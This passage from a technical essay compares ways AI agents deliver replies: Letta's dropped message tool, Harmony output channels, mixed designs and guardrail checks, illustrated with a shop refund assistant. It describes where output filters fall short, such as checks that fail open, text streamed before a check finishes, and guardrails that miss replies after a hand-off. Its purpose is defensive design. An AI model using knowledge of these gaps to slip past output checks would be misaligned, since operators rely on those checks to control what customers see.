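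### Letta's reversal

In Letta's MemGPT design, agents replied only through `send_message`. Its successor, `letta_v1_agent`, introduced in October 2025, has neither that tool nor heartbeats. The model replies in ordinary text, and its turn ends when it stops calling tools.

Letta says it made the change because developers now train models differently. MemGPT needed extra tool arguments to get the model to reason and to keep the loop running. Developers have since trained models to reason between tool calls, carry out multi-step tasks and decide when to finish. They also tune their models to their own agent software. Letta therefore argues that a harness should stay "in-distribution", meaning it should ask the model for patterns that appeared in its training.

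According to Letta, the new design significantly improves performance with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The announcement includes no scores or test names. The new design also replaced prompted reasoning with the models' own reasoning, changed how a turn ends and shortened the system prompt, and any of these changes could account for an improvement. Letta says the difference in performance between the two kinds of reasoning is unclear and probably varies with the task. The claim deserves some weight because Letta has run both designs, but it doesn't show how much using a message tool lowers performance.

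OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers a newer model, gives the training argument limited support. It warns that messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, perhaps because training rewarded polish less in those messages than in answers to people. However, the prompt OpenAI suggests to fix this also asks for proper spacing in the final answer, so the problem may not be specific to messages between agents.

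The argument also depends on training practices, which can change. If developers start training models on many conversations that use message tools, replying through a tool will become familiar to the models too.

#### What Letta gave up

Letta lists several losses. Models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o mini, no longer get a prompt to reason before they act, which could matter for a calculation like the £14 refund. Developers can't edit a model's built-in reasoning or pass it to a different model, as they could with the `thinking` argument. An agent that wakes on a timer needs custom instructions explaining this, because it no longer has information about heartbeats.

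Tool rules also no longer apply to replies, because a reply is no longer a tool call. The shop can still require an order lookup first, but only with its own filter, which must hold any closing text about a refund until a lookup from the same turn appears in the log.

Letta's *Architecture migration guide* tells developers to clear an agent's message history if it contains `send_message` calls, because those calls can make the import fail. The agent keeps its long-term memory but loses recent messages, so a customer halfway through a complaint might have to explain it again. The guide also warns that a migrated agent may make too many tool calls or loop indefinitely when attempting to reproduce heartbeats. The remedy is to state in the instructions when the agent should stop.

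The announcement presents the simpler system prompt as a benefit, saying that models already understand the loop. The new default prompt still tells the model to call another tool to continue, and to end its response without a tool call to yield control. Letta advises against migrating if an agent works well on an older model or if other software depends on `send_message`.

Letta later refocused on agents that run programs and edit files on a computer, and deprecated tool rules altogether "to avoid inhibiting frontier capabilities". It gives no measurements of what the rules had inhibited. A fixed rule may well hinder an agent that has to find its own way through a programming task. The shop's task is narrower, so it has good reason to keep a few fixed rules, even if it has to enforce them in its own code.

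#### A message tool for chat platforms

Letta has since returned to a message tool for some purposes. In July 2026, Letta's *Channels* described how agents connect to Slack, Telegram, Discord, WhatsApp and Signal, where they could reply only by calling a tool named `MessageChannel`. By November, Letta had added an optional relay mode that posts the agent's finished message automatically, but the tool remained the default.

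Letta's documentation doesn't explain this choice, but its *Custom channels* treats a chat platform as a place to deliver messages, separate from the agent's own conversation. When an agent serves its owner and several outside chats, it may be unclear who its closing text is for, which would be a reason to make the agent name the destination. But an agent can reply on a chat platform without a message tool. Mastra is another agent toolkit, and its *Channels* documentation describes streaming the agent's ordinary response back to Slack, Discord or Telegram.

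### Output channels built into the model's format

A model can also label its reply without calling a tool. The gpt-oss models do this with their `analysis`, `commentary` and `final` channels, which are part of a format called Harmony. Each message begins with a header that names its channel, and the header of a tool call also names the tool as recipient. For the refund question, the model's output might look like this (the wording is invented):

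| Channel | Recipient | Content | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `analysis` | None | "Need the order record." | The model continues writing |
| `commentary` | `functions.lookup_order` | `{"order_id": "4417"}` | The model stops, and the harness runs the lookup |
| `analysis` | None | "Approved. Give date and amount only." | The model continues writing |
| `final` | None | "We approved your refund of £38 on 3 March. It should reach your card by 10 March." | The model stops, and the turn ends |

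This takes two model calls, the same as an unlabelled direct reply. The label comes before the first word of the message, so the harness can withhold the `analysis` text and start streaming as soon as the header contains `final`. OpenAI's Harmony library reports the current channel and recipient as each token arrives.

The developer has to trust the model to choose the right channel, because the model generates the channel name, as it learned to do in training. The harness can route text by channel without error, but the customer would still receive nothing if the model put the refund date in `analysis` and stopped, and she would read the fraud note if the model put it in `final`. Constrained decoding could force the model to write a valid header, but couldn't determine which of the three channels was appropriate. A shop that uses Harmony therefore still needs a filter on `final`.

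The developer also depends on the software that reads the labels. In a LangChain forum thread, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, users discuss raw formatting in an agent's output. One participant blames the model rather than the toolkit but hadn't tested this, so the thread doesn't establish the cause.

Under Harmony's rules, the harness should drop earlier `analysis` text from the next prompt after a `final` message, although tool calls can stay. An operator who wants the dropped text for audits has to save it elsewhere. If the model has just called a tool, the harness should keep the reasoning that led to the call. If users want to follow the model's thinking, OpenAI recommends showing them a summary written by a second model that also filters out harmful content. The shop would have to tell that model about the fraud review too.

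The `phase` field in OpenAI's Responses API is a similar label. An application that stores the conversation itself has to send each label back unchanged. OpenAI warns that if the application drops the labels, the model may stop early or confuse preambles with final answers, but it gives no figures. The model marketplace OpenRouter explains that applications on the older Chat Completions API can't use the field because each response there holds only one message.

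### Output checks in agent toolkits

Developers can use existing guardrails to filter direct replies. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes output guardrails, which check or redact the final output before it leaves the system, and tool guardrails, which check a particular tool's arguments or result.

Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. If the shop's refund agent hands a customer over to a complaints agent, which then writes the reply, the refund agent's output guardrails won't check that reply. A message that an agent emails through a tool also needs a tool guardrail. So the shop would have to attach its rules to every agent that can write the final reply and every tool that can send a message to a person.

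Tool calls have an advantage when a message needs human approval. The toolkit can pause a run before a tool call, save its state and resume the same run once someone has decided, even the next morning. OpenAI describes this only for tool calls, so a shop that wants staff to approve direct replies would probably have to build its own approval queue.

The default behaviour when a check fails to run may also surprise operators. In a separate guardrails package from OpenAI, the run continues, and OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe". Handschuh and colleagues use almost the same term for the opposite policy, in which a check that returns nothing counts as a warning. For personal data, the shop would want the package's strict mode, which raises an error.

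The default in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* is to finish every check before showing any text. The alternative runs the output checks while the text streams, so a violation may appear briefly.

A harness could compromise by checking and releasing one sentence at a time. At the 50 tokens per second assumed earlier, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write, plus the time for the check. The check would catch "fraud review" before the customer saw it. It would help less with a reply that is condescending only as a whole, since she would have read most of it before the problem could be detected.

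A preamble can make the wait easier. OpenAI's *Model guidance* suggests a visible update of one or two sentences before the first tool call in longer tasks. The shop could check a preamble such as "I'll look up that order" almost instantly and show it, so that only the final answer has to wait for the slower judge.

### Direct answers, with tools for everything else

In mixed designs, the assistant answers in ordinary text and uses a tool for messages that need a specific recipient or an attachment, or that must be sent at a particular time. OpenClaw's `automatic` mode works this way, using the tool for files and images.

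Claude Code does something similar when a user connects it to Telegram, Discord or iMessage. Claude answers a person at the terminal in ordinary text, but it answers messages from these services through a tool that sends the reply to the service. According to Anthropic, the terminal shows the incoming message, the tool call and a confirmation such as "sent", but not the text of the reply.

Questions are another good use for a tool, because the user may take a while to answer. In Anthropic's agent software, a question from Claude reaches the application through the same callback as a request to approve a tool. For long waits, Anthropic advises deferring the call so that the program can close and resume later.

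OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes tools that let the model keep working while it waits for their results. GPT-6.2 can ask questions through such a tool. For example, the shop's assistant could ask a customer whether they want a replacement or a refund for a lost lamp, and check the stock before the customer answers.

A mixed design limits the harm when the assistant forgets to call a tool. For example, the shop's assistant might answer customers directly and use an `alert_staff` tool only for suspected fraud. If it forgets the tool, staff miss an alert, but the customer still gets her refund date. This design suits a shop where most messages are answers, but not one where the alerts matter more. The shop also has to filter and log two routes, which is easier if both pass through one check just before delivery.

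### How the four designs compare

Only one cell in this table, marked M, rests on measurement. It comes from Fan's maths experiment and doesn't show how often a current assistant would miss a call. R marks reports by engineers or vendors, and D marks what follows from a product's documentation or design.

| | Missed replies | Control of timing | Ease of steering tone | Streaming | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
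| Tool-only delivery | High risk with some models: GPT-4o-mini skipped an optional tool in 92 of 100 responses (M) | Strong, including silence and several messages per task (D) | Harder, according to one engineer (R) | The harness must display a half-written tool argument (D) | One log can hold every message sent through the tool, but some output may bypass it (D) |
| Filtered direct replies | Low risk, though a token limit can leave a reply empty (D) | Limited to progress notes and a closing reply (D) | Easier, according to the same engineer (R) | Easy, but the customer may see text before the check finishes (D) | The log must record what the interface displayed (D) |
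| Model-native channels | Possible if the model chooses the wrong label (D) or the application loses it (R) | Limited to preambles and a final answer (D) | No direct evidence | Can start once the `final` label appears (D) | Labels show the intended reader if the operator saves them (D) |
| Mixed designs | Low risk for answers, higher for alerts (D) | Strong for alerts and questions (D) | Easier for answers than for tool messages, if the engineer's report holds generally (R) | Easy for answers (D) | The log must cover both routes (D) |
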